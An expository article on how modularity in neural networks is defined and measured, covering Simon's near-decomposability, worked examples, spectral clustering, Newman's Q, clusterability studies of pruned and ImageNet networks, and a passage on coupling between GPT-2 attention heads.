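# Structural, functional and causal modularity in neural networks

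## Three meanings of "module" in a neural network

Modularity is the degree to which an artificial neural network consists of parts, called modules, that a researcher can describe or handle largely separately. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compare modularity to beauty in art, as something everyone considers important but nobody can define. The definition above doesn't specify what makes a part separable, and researchers use different criteria. Some call a network modular because its connections form clusters, others because groups of its elements specialise in different tasks, and others because they can damage or change one of its functions while leaving the rest intact. A network can meet one of these criteria without meeting another.

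### Units, weights and activations

An artificial neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another, for example the pixels of a photograph into a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. It is made up of units, also called neurons. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation, which is passed to further units. Each weight is the strength of one connection, and a weight of zero has the same effect as no connection.

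Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody assigns a function to any particular unit. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Some measures of modularity use only the weights and others use only the activations, which is one reason they can give different results.

Most networks arrange their units in layers. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, describe the general scheme as a chain of operations, each applied to the result of the one before. If $a_k$ is the list of activations at layer $k$, and $f_k$ is the operation that layer performs, then $a_k = f_k(a_{k-1})$, where $a_0$ is the input. In a recurrent network, a type common in small experiments on modularity, a layer also receives its own activations from the previous time step.

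Most large language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the stream starts as an initial code for the token, and each layer then "reads" from it by taking weighted sums of its entries and "writes" to it by adding a result. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the initial code and everything earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing itself. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also treats it as the transformer's main communication channel.

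A shared channel of this kind makes it harder to divide a network into parts. Because every layer adds to the same stream, a layer can influence all the layers after it. Elhage and colleagues express this influence as "virtual weights", the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights. Anyone looking for clusters in a graph of a transformer has to decide whether to include these virtual weights.

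Yet components that share the stream can stay separate. The stream of a large model can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and an attention head, a component that moves information from one token to another, often works with only 64 or 128 of them. Two heads can therefore write to entirely different parts of the stream and never interact. How much trained models separate their components this way has to be measured, and competition for dimensions works against it. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions of the stream by about a hundred to one. They expect the layers to share dimensions through superposition, in which a model represents more features than there are dimensions by using directions that partly overlap.

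### Directions and subspaces

The "portions" of the stream can be directions or subspaces as well as individual entries in the list. If a layer has a thousand units, its activations for one input are a thousand numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space with one axis per unit. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of units, such as "unit 1 and unit 2 rise together". Each unit's own axis is one of infinitely many directions. A subspace is the set of directions you can make by combining a few chosen ones.

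For example, suppose a network has to represent an object's size, $s$, and brightness, $b$, in a layer with two units, and that after training one unit has activation $s + b$ and the other $s - b$. Both units respond to both properties, but later layers can recover the size as half the sum of the activations and the brightness as half their difference. If $s = 3$ and $b = 1$, the activations are 4 and 2, so half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1.

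Ablation removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or its value on another input, to see what the network can no longer do. If we set the first unit to zero, the layer holds 0 and 2, and later layers compute the wrong size (1) and the wrong brightness (−1). If we instead remove the direction in which the two units rise together, by subtracting 3 from each, the layer holds 1 and −1. The size is then 0, but the brightness is still 1. So the layer's two cleanly separable parts are directions rather than individual units.

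Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. The architecture therefore does not favor any set of axes, though training may. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared one small language model with others by pairing each unit in one model with its best match in the other, then repeated the comparison after a random rotation. The average correlation between matched units was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The gap was small but had the same sign in all twelve pairs of models. The original axes also fell well short of the best rotation the researchers could find. Single units in language models are therefore somewhat more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures, but a researcher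 who examines only single units may still miss a good deal.

### The three questions

With this vocabulary it is possible to say exactly what the competing definitions ask.

*Structural modularity* is the division of a network into groups of units, with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. To test for it, a researcher treats the network as a graph, with units as nodes and the sizes of the weights as the strengths of the links, and looks for such groups. This requires only the weights, so the researcher doesn't have to run the network on any input.

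*Functional modularity* is the division of units into groups that respond to, or contribute to, different tasks or features. Evidence of this specialisation usually comes from activations recorded while the network performs one task and then another.

A network has *causal modularity* if an intervention on one part can change one function without changing the others. Observation alone cannot establish this. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses a standard from neuroscience called double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares function B, and damage to another part does the reverse.

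All of these meanings draw on Herbert Simon's older idea of near-decomposability, which describes systems whose parts interact strongly within subsystems and weakly, but not negligibly, between them.

The answers to these three questions need not agree, as in an office where twenty people handle payroll and customer orders. The structural question is whether the office has clusters, and it has two if people sit in two rooms and talk mostly to others in the same room. The functional question is what each person does, which we can learn from job titles if they are accurate. The causal question is whether payroll can stop while orders keep going out, which we can learn from what happens when people are absent.

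The seating may be neatly divided even though everyone in both rooms does some payroll and some orders. The job titles may be clear too, yet if the payroll clerk is the only person who can restart the server that both jobs depend on, everything stops when she is ill. Another specialist's absence may have no effect because a colleague covers for him. An office with no separate rooms or job titles can still have separable functions. If all twenty people do payroll in the morning and orders in the afternoon, the manager can cancel the mornings and lose only payroll. The module in that office is the morning rather than any person, and it corresponds to a subspace in which every unit takes part but which carries a single function.

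Trained networks show the same kinds of mismatch. Béna and Goodman built a recurrent network from two densely connected groups of units, gave each group its own handwritten digit to recognise, and varied the number of links between the groups. They measured the modularity of the wiring with Q, the share of connections inside groups minus the share expected by chance. In their design, Q could not exceed 0.5. In networks with a Q of 0.35, which looks strongly modular, the groups could show little or no specialisation in their own digits.

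Saha and colleagues found that tasks can be at least partly separable in a network even when its units are not specialised. They trained recurrent networks on a set of cognitive tasks and looked at two tasks with no computational steps in common. In networks whose units use the smooth function tanh, most units took part in both tasks. Ablating the most specialised units gave a double-dissociation score of zero, while ablating subspaces found by a learned linear map gave 0.47.

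### Conflicting labels

Papers use "functional" in different senses. Saha and colleagues use "functional modularity" to mean causal modularity, since their criterion is a double dissociation. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) also argues for a "functional" definition, because modules found by clustering connections or activation statistics may not match the functions that a network performs. Its modules are subsets of weights, found by switching other weights off, so its definition is also closer to the causal one. By contrast, *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes structural modularity from the weights of a recurrent network and separately measures how differently two groups of units correlate with the network's two outputs. The second measurement is functional in the narrower sense, since it involves no intervention.

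A claim that looks like a finding can also be true by definition. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) states that clustered wiring is necessary but not sufficient for functional modularity. The claim that it is not sufficient is empirical, and Béna and Goodman's networks support it. But the review's definition makes clustered wiring necessary, because it says functional modularity arises when each cluster in the wiring takes on a sub-function of the task. Someone who defines functional modularity by the effects of interventions has no reason to accept without evidence that clustered wiring is necessary.

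### Why the answer matters for explanation

Much research on trained networks depends on dividing them into parts. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how networks produce their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as taking a network apart and studying the pieces in isolation. In the cycle it describes, researchers divide the network into components, propose a role for each, and test the proposals. A bad division makes the later steps unreliable. A researcher may describe a component correctly under the conditions of one experiment and then find that it does something else when the rest of the network is in a different state.

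Neurons, attention heads and layers are poor candidates for modules, though an engineer would name them first. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated features, and that some representations may extend over several layers. A complete wiring diagram is not enough to identify modules either. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) cite the worm *C. elegans*, whose neurons and connections biologists have mapped in full, but they still cannot say how its nervous system produces its behaviour.

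Lee and colleagues explain that the components of conventional software interact through defined interfaces, so an engineer can check or replace one component without re-examining the whole program. Dividing a neural network into pieces does not guarantee this. A divided classifier may keep its accuracy on test data but behave differently near its decision boundary, where a small change in the input changes the answer. When Lee and colleagues tested divided networks near that boundary, language models largely kept their original behaviour, but vision models frequently did not.

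The kind of modularity an explanation needs depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to delete a dangerous ability from a model without harming its other abilities needs causal modularity, and a neat cluster in the weights at most suggests where to look. Functional modularity is enough for a catalogue of what different units respond to. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention in a given research context. This seems right, but some divisions are still better than others, because once the purpose is fixed, a proposed module either behaves independently in the required sense or doesn't.

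A network may also have no suitable division. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes a method for splitting a network's parameters into mechanisms, with the proviso "if such mechanisms exist". Others are more pessimistic. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that we can inspect every weight of a trained network and still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. They suspect that there may be no compact explanation, because the network has absorbed the complexity of the world it learned from. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in the AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, group today's models with the weather and the brain as complex systems that do not reduce to simple mechanisms. The strongest form of this view is that trained networks are irreducibly distributed and have no modules,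 because every function involves many units and every unit serves many functions.

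## Simon's near-decomposability as the common model

Simon (1962) described near-decomposability in *The Architecture of Complexity*, where he looked for properties that business firms, living cells and physical materials have in common. He argued that complex systems are mostly hierarchies, meaning that they consist of subsystems with subsystems of their own, and that parts usually interact more strongly within a subsystem than across its boundary.

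Simon's simplest case is a gas. In a thin gas, the forces between molecules are so weak that a physicist can treat each molecule as if it were alone, and Simon calls such a system decomposable. In a denser gas, these forces begin to matter but are still much weaker than the forces inside each molecule, which makes the gas nearly decomposable.

### The heat-exchange building

Simon's main example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but imperfect insulators. Thin partitions, which insulate poorly, divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the temperature at first varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. Several days later, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

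To describe this mathematically, let $r_{ij}$ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle $i$ to cubicle $j$ for each degree of difference between them. If we list the cubicles room by room and write these rates in a matrix, the large entries all lie in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. Every entry outside the blocks is either zero or smaller than some small number $\varepsilon$. A system with a matrix like this has two properties:

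- In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others.
- In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Here the aggregate is the average temperature of a room.

The proof is in an earlier paper, Ando and Simon's *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961), which showed that one can represent a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems, one for each block, combined with an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. The independent subsystems describe the system's short-run behavior, and the aggregate system describes its long-run behavior.

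A building with two rooms, A and B, and two cubicles in each is small enough to work out in full. Let the exchange rate be 1 between cubicles in the same room, and 0.01 between cubicles that face each other across the wall (A1 and B1, A2 and B2). With the cubicles in the order A1, A2, B1, B2, the matrix is

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0.01 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.01 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}
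$$

The temperature of A1 changes at the rate

$$
\frac{dA_1}{dt} = (A_2 - A_1) + 0.01\,(B_1 - A_1),
$$

and the equations for the other cubicles have the same form. Adding and subtracting them gives three quantities that each shrink in proportion to $e^{-rt}$, with a different rate $r$:

- The difference between the two room averages has a rate of 0.02.
- The sum of the differences inside the rooms, $(A_1 - A_2) + (B_1 - B_2)$, has a rate of 2.
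- The gap between those inside differences, $(A_1 - A_2) - (B_1 - B_2)$, has a rate of 2.02.

Differences inside rooms therefore vanish about a hundred times as fast as the difference between rooms. Suppose A1 starts at 30 degrees, A2 at 20, and both cubicles in room B at 15. At time 3, both cubicles in room A are at about 24.7 degrees and differ by less than 0.03, while room B is at about 15.3. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to predict later temperatures. The initial 10-degree difference between A1 and A2 also has almost no effect inside room B, where the two cubicles never differ by more than 0.02 degrees.

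The separation depends on how weak the links between rooms are. If we raise the rate between facing cubicles from 0.01 to 0.5, the three rates become 1, 2 and 3, and no clear stage remains in which each room has settled internally while the rooms still differ. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) works out how the accuracy of the approximation depends on the strongest coupling between blocks. The accuracy also depends on how strongly the parts within each block are coupled. A room whose own partitions are nearly as thick as its outer walls won't settle quickly, however well those walls insulate it.

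Near-decomposability is therefore a matter of degree, and we have to choose $\varepsilon$. The choice is easy in chemistry because the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while a hydrogen bond has about 10. If we set $\varepsilon$ just below the strength of a covalent bond, the system separates into molecules. The connection strengths in a trained network need not have a similar gap.

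### The watchmakers

Simon also gave a reason to expect such systems to be common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and makes a watch from ten of the larger ones. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

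Suppose the chance of an interruption is 0.01 each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without interruption. The probability of this is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 4 in 100,000. Hora has to complete 111 subassemblies, but each attempt succeeds with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.9. Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

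An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives a factor nearer 2,000, since Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170. Simon's figure is higher because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts. That is roughly how many Hora loses in an interruption, but most of his attempts succeed and use all ten. The correction makes little difference to the argument, and Simon said that one could not take the number seriously.

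Simon's watchmaker parable shows that stable intermediate forms greatly shorten the time a system takes to form from parts when disturbances destroy unfinished work. It doesn't show that every complex system is modular, or that stable subassemblies have separate functions. A group of gears can hold together on the bench but do nothing useful until it is in the watch.

The parable's conditions also don't hold for a trained network. All the units are present before training begins, and training adjusts their weights together. Interrupting training leaves the weights at their current values. Evolutionary arguments for modules in the mind rely on reasoning like Simon's, but they concern something that evolved.

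Another of Simon's examples is closer to training. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a blind search would take about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. Training also provides partial feedback, because it calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error. But it does this whether or not the network has modules, so successful training is not evidence that a network is modular.

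### Simon's two qualifications

Simon thought that economies were nearly decomposable, because the price of a commodity depends mostly on the prices and quantities of a few others and on some overall averages. But he noted an exception in the consumption sector, which has strong links to most of the economy because consumers buy from most industries. He therefore concluded that the notion of decomposability needed a slight modification.

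The residual stream of a transformer resembles the consumption sector, since every layer reads from it and writes to it. But the rest of the economy still has blocks when we set consumption aside, because steelmakers still buy from mines, whereas almost no interaction between layers remains if we set aside the residual stream. A slight modification is therefore not enough for transformers. A researcher has to divide the stream itself into subspaces, or replace it with the virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues define, and then check whether any blocks appear.

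Simon's other, more troubling qualification is that complex systems without a hierarchy "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than we have. Hierarchies may therefore seem common partly because they are the systems we can recognise. Similarly, researchers may find modules in neural networks because their methods can only find modules. A clustering algorithm, for example, can divide a network into groups even when the division means very little.

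Simon left open which explanation was right, but he thought evolution's tendency to produce hierarchies was at least half the answer. That reply relies on the watchmaker argument, which does not apply to trained networks, so the worry is more serious for them than for the systems Simon had in mind.

### What does not carry over to a trained network

Simon's two properties describe what happens over time, and many networks have nothing that corresponds to the building's gradual approach to a uniform temperature. In a feedforward network, activations pass from input to output once. Treating depth as time gives only a loose analogy, because each layer normally has its own weights, whereas the same matrix governs the building at every moment. A recurrent network is closer to Simon's model because it reuses its weights at every step, but new input may arrive at each step, and the network may have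 to produce an output before its activations settle.

If we leave out time, near-decomposability means that a change inside one block should have large effects within that block and small effects elsewhere. In Simon's building example, the effects elsewhere are small because the links are weak and heat flow is proportional to link strength. Most units in a neural network apply a nonlinear function, so a weak link can have a large effect. For example, a unit might output 1 if its summed input exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. If its own block supplies 0.995, an extra 0.01 from another block changes its output from 0 to 1.

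Living things amplify small signals in a similar way. Wimsatt (1994), in *The Ontology of Complex Systems*, mentions that the human eye can detect a single photon. He expects large-scale regularities to break down more often where a system responds directly to small-scale events that would otherwise average out.

The approximation can still hold when a system is nonlinear. Fisher (1963), in *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale*, found similar results for the long-run behaviour of one kind of nonlinear system, a model of prices in an economy. But this does not show that the same is true of a network trained to classify images, so we have to test whether weak links have weak effects in that network.

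There is also no agreed quantity to put in the matrix. In the building, the only interaction is the flow of heat, and the rates are never negative. A network's weights can be positive or negative, so the effects of two strong connections can cancel out. The size of a weight can also be misleading. Many networks use units that output their summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 can make a weak incoming connection look strong, even though the network still computes exactly what it did before.

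### One matrix filled in three ways

The choice of quantity matters outside neural networks too. Simon observed that we identify the parts of a cell by where they are, but the parts of a society by who interacts with whom. He thought that the strength of interaction could identify the parts of both, since things that interact strongly are usually close together, though nerve cells and telephone wires are exceptions. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, points out that a complex thing often has several types of interaction, each of which gives a different network, and advises choosing the type relevant to the problem.

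For a neural network, there are three main choices for the matrix entries, which lead to the three definitions of modularity. If the entries are the sizes of the weights, blocks in the matrix indicate structural modularity. If each entry is the similarity between two units' responses over many inputs, blocks indicate a form of functional modularity. For causal modularity, the entries are the effects of ablation. The rows are the parts that a researcher removes and the columns are the network's functions, so the table (a damage matrix) need not be square. It has blocks if removing the parts in one group of rows impairs one group of functions and spares the rest.

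These matrices can have quite different patterns even when they all correctly describe the same very simple network. Suppose two chains of units have no connections between them, both detect the same kind of edge in an image, and the network's output is the larger of their two signals. The matrix of weights has two blocks, one for each chain. The matrix of similarities has only one block, because all the units respond to the same images. The damage matrix is all zeros if we ablate one chain at a time, because the other chain still produces the output.

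In practice, researchers don't know in advance which units belong together. The units have no natural order, so any blocks stay hidden until an algorithm reorders the units to reveal them, using a criterion such as the modularity score Q or the normalised cut.

Biologists have also tried to define parts independently of what they do. McShea (2000), in *Functional Complexity in Organisms*, defines a part as a system with strong internal connections and some isolation from its surroundings. A conference call is a part in this sense, even though the callers are far apart. If an electronic fault connects a group of strangers, their call is still a part, but it has no function.

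McShea nevertheless expects natural selection to have concentrated functions in the parts of organisms to some extent, because a function requires coordination among the components that perform it and protection from outside interference. Training might have a similar effect on networks if interference between tasks raises the error. McShea's argument doesn't establish this, however, and the two chains show that clear parts can exist without a division of labour.

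### Decomposition and localisation

Near-decomposability is also a working assumption in much of biology and neuroscience. *Discovering Complexity* (Bechtel and Richardson, 1993) describes two strategies for explaining a system: decomposition, which identifies the smaller tasks the system has to perform, and localisation, which assigns those tasks to particular components. In the damage matrix, decomposition provides the columns, and localisation is a claim about which rows affect them. Both strategies assume that nature is decomposable and hierarchical to a significant degree, and Bechtel and Richardson stress that they can fail because this is sometimes false.

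*Dynamics and Decomposition* (Bechtel, 1997) uses the study of language to illustrate how such explanations develop. In 1861, Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to a single area at the front of the brain. Carl Wernicke then distinguished several language-related tasks and assigned them to different areas. Later researchers often find feedback between the components as well. Bechtel and Richardson call the result an integrated system, in which the components do different jobs but constantly influence one another.

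An integrated system can fit Simon's model only loosely. Bechtel's example is a map of the macaque visual system with 32 regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of those possible. Such dense wiring gives little reason to expect isolated blocks, but researchers still think that different regions process colour, shape and movement. Bechtel therefore defends only a weak form of modularity, in which components do different jobs but share information.

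He also warns against deciding in advance what the tasks are. James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with hinged arms on a spindle. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and a linkage begins to close the steam valve. A computer program could do the same job in separate steps, such as measuring the speed and calculating a correction. The governor also has parts with distinct roles, but they do not correspond to these steps. Similarly, someone who looks in a network for the steps a programmer would have written may miss a good division into other parts.

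Some critics think that even this weaker view claims too much. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that some explanations in systems neuroscience violate both decomposition and localisation. *Decomposing complexity*, a thesis on biochemical pathways, defends analysing their parts separately but rejects near-decomposability as the wrong kind of modularity to look for in them. A system that does not fit Simon's model may therefore still have parts that are useful to analyse separately.

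### Divisions that do not coincide

The damage matrix and the weight matrix may each have clear blocks and still divide the network differently. Wimsatt studied this situation in organisms. He calls anatomy, physiology and genetics perspectives, because each has its own variables and its own way of dividing an organism into parts, and biologists can solve some problems within one perspective without using the others. He distinguishes three ways the divisions from two perspectives can be related. They may coincide in space. One may nest inside the other, so that the parts in one perspective are whole systems in another. Or they may overlap arbitrarily, which he considers common in biology, psychology and society.

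Nested divisions cause little trouble. Williams and colleagues explain that a neuroscientist can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, and then explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Arbitrary overlap is much harder to handle. Suppose the weights divide four units into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, while their responses divide them into {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Neither division is nested within the other, and subdividing the groups until both agree leaves only single units.

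Wimsatt calls this descriptive complexity. He calls a system interactionally complex when many problems about it require information from more than one perspective. A system can be simple for one purpose and complex for another. The weights alone are enough to tell which of the four units above are connected, but working out how the units that respond alike influence one another requires both divisions.

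Wimsatt also partly answers the worry that we find modules because we can only see modules. He calls something robust if we can detect it in several independent ways. If three methods each have a 20% chance of a false result and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. The calculation depends on that independence, which is easy to overestimate. Biologists once believed that bacteria contained an organelle called the mesosome, which appeared under various treatments. Its size and number varied with the method of preparation in ways that made no sense for a real organelle, and it is now widely considered an artefact.

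Independence is also hard to secure in a neural network, because the weights determine both how units respond and what happens when they are ablated. Two units with strong connections from the same source will tend to respond alike, and may also fall into the same cluster, even if they contribute to different functions. We should therefore expect some agreement between the matrices in any network. This agreement is evidence of a module only if it exceeds what the same methods find in a suitable null model, a randomised network used as a baseline.

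## The structural view: modules as clusters in the weight graph

On the structural view, a network's modules are the blocks in its weight matrix. The best argument for looking there is that, for a given architecture, the weights, together with the biases (the constants that units add to their summed inputs), determine what the network does on every possible input. If the network has separable parts, the separation must be present in these numbers.

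Clustering the weights also requires no list of tasks. Researchers who group units by their activations have to choose the inputs, and those who ablate units have to choose which functions to test, so both can miss an ability nobody thought to look for. A cluster in the weights could lead them to a mechanism that no test input has triggered.

The thesis *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* treats clustering as a first step towards understanding a network as a multi-step computer program. The clusters are only candidate parts, since not every cluster passed the thesis's tests of importance and coherence.

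### From a network to a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) studied multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in one layer can connect to every unit in the next, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image.

In the graph of a perceptron, each unit is a node, including the input pixels and the output scores. Two nodes are linked if they are in adjacent layers and the weight between them is not zero, and the strength of the link is the weight's absolute value. In the graph of a convolutional network, each node is a channel, which consists of all the units that apply one filter at different positions. The strength of a link is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the part of the filter that joins the two channels.

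The resulting weight graph contains less information than the network's weights and biases, which may be the whole mechanism. It omits the biases and the signs of the weights, so a connection that excites a unit looks the same as one that inhibits it. It also omits the direction of connections, which most researchers ignore for simplicity, according to *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*.

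### The normalised cut

A network with six units can show how the measures work. It has three layers (inputs, hidden units and outputs), each with one unit labelled A and one labelled B. Weights between units with the same letter have size 4, and weights between units with different letters have size 1. There are four weights of each size, so the total link strength is 20.

The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how much connection strength crosses the boundaries between groups. For a division into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, it is

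$$
\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)}{\text{vol}(X_i)},
$$

where $W(X_i,\bar{X}_i)$ is the total strength of the links from group $X_i$ to the rest of the network. A unit's degree is the total strength of its links, and $\text{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the degrees in the group.

In the example, each input and output has a degree of 5 and each hidden unit has a degree of 10, so the A units have a volume of 20. Links with a total strength of 4 leave the group, and 4/20 = 0.2. The B units give the same result, so the n-cut is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it, here 20%.

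Dividing by volume penalizes lopsided splits. If we split off a single input, all its links cross the boundary, and the n-cut rises to 5/5 + 5/35, or about 1.14.

Nobody can check every division of a large network, because the number of divisions grows exponentially with the number of units. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem. To find two groups, it gives each unit a position $u_i$ on a line and looks for the positions that minimise

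$$
\frac{\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}(u_i-u_j)^2}{\sum_i d_i u_i^2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i d_i u_i = 0,
$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between units $i$ and $j$, and $d_i$ is the degree of unit $i$. The numerator is large if strongly linked units are far apart. The condition on the right rules out putting every unit at the same point.

The best positions form an eigenvector of a matrix called the normalised Laplacian, $I - D^{-1}A$, where $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal. A computer can find this eigenvector quickly. In the six-unit network, every A unit is at 1 and every B unit is at −1, and the minimum is 0.4, which is exactly the n-cut.

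Most networks do not separate so cleanly, and many units end up at intermediate positions. To find $k$ groups, the algorithm computes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which gives each unit $k$ coordinates. Then k-means, a standard clustering procedure, groups units with nearby coordinates. The result may not be the best division, and the researcher has to choose $k$.

### Newman's Q

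An n-cut means little without a baseline, whereas Newman's modularity score Q has one built in. *A Review of Modularization Techniques* explains why it needs one. If we simply counted the connections inside groups, the best division would always be a single group containing everything. Q therefore subtracts the amount we would expect inside the groups by chance:

$$
Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j).
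$$

Here $m$ is the total link strength, and $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if units $i$ and $j$ are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term $d_i d_j/2m$ is the expected strength of the link between units $i$ and $j$ in a null model that preserves every unit's degree but otherwise places links at random.

In the six-unit network, links inside the two groups have 16 of the 20 units of total link strength, a share of 0.8. Each group has half of the total degree, so a random link has a one in four chance of falling inside group A and the same chance for group B. The expected share is therefore 0.5, and Q is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If all eight weights had size 2.5 instead, every degree would stay the same, but only half the link strength would fall inside the groups and Q would be zero.

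Researchers can also use Q to compare divisions with different numbers of groups, so they can search for the highest Q without choosing $k$ in advance.

### Pruned networks and their shuffles

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* grew out of and supersedes *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which studied small perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 units. After the main training, the researchers pruned the networks, gradually removing 90% of the weights while training continued. They then divided each network into four clusters and compared its n-cut with those of 320 shuffled versions, in which the weights within each layer were randomly rearranged. Shuffling preserves the sizes of the weights but destroys any pattern in which units connect to each other.

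The researchers trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images:

- All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles.
- Seven of the ten trained on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, did so. (The paper's text rounds this to two thirds.)
- Only one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, did so. Five of the ten were less clustered than all of their shuffles.

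With dropout, a training method that randomly switches units off, the figures rose to ten, ten and nine.

These results show that training can arrange weights into clusters, but the clusters were weak. In the Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout, about 47% of an average cluster's connection strength led outside it, compared with about 50% in the shuffled networks. The researchers described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

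Filan and colleagues extended the work to convolutional networks in 2021, usually with 12 clusters and 50 shuffles. Perceptrons trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST were again more clusterable than all their shuffles, as long as training included no penalty on weight size. Small convolutional networks were never more clusterable than all their shuffles after pruning. A larger one trained on CIFAR-10 was reliably so only with both dropout and pruning.

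They also examined six convolutional networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles. Dividing their n-cuts by 12 gives the share of an average cluster's connection strength that leaves it:

| Network | Trained | Shuffled (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% |
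| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

The n-cut of ResNet-50 is about 60 standard deviations below the mean of its shuffles, so the difference is not due to chance, but it is only half a percentage point. A shuffle test can show that training has produced some clustering, but not whether the clusters are separate enough to study one at a time. Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut, but its shuffles score almost as low, and Filan and colleagues attribute its score to an architecture designed in modules.

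### A map of GPT-2's attention heads

In a transformer, components in different layers communicate through the residual stream, so a graph that links only adjacent layers is unsuitable. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, instead measures how closely the directions one component writes to match the directions a later component reads from. If $W$ is the first component's write matrix and $R$ the second's read matrix, their coupling coefficient is

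$$
C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\,\lVert W \rVert_F},
$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The product $RW$ is the matrix of virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues describe. The coefficient is 0 if the reader cannot pick up anything the writer adds, and 1 if both use the same single direction. For randomly oriented components, the average of $C^2$ is one divided by the number of dimensions in the stream.

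Wang computed this coefficient for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, which has twelve heads in each of twelve layers. An attention head's queries and keys determine which tokens it takes information from, and its values determine what information it takes. An earlier head can influence any of the three, so each pair of heads in different layers has three possible channels, making 28,512 in all.

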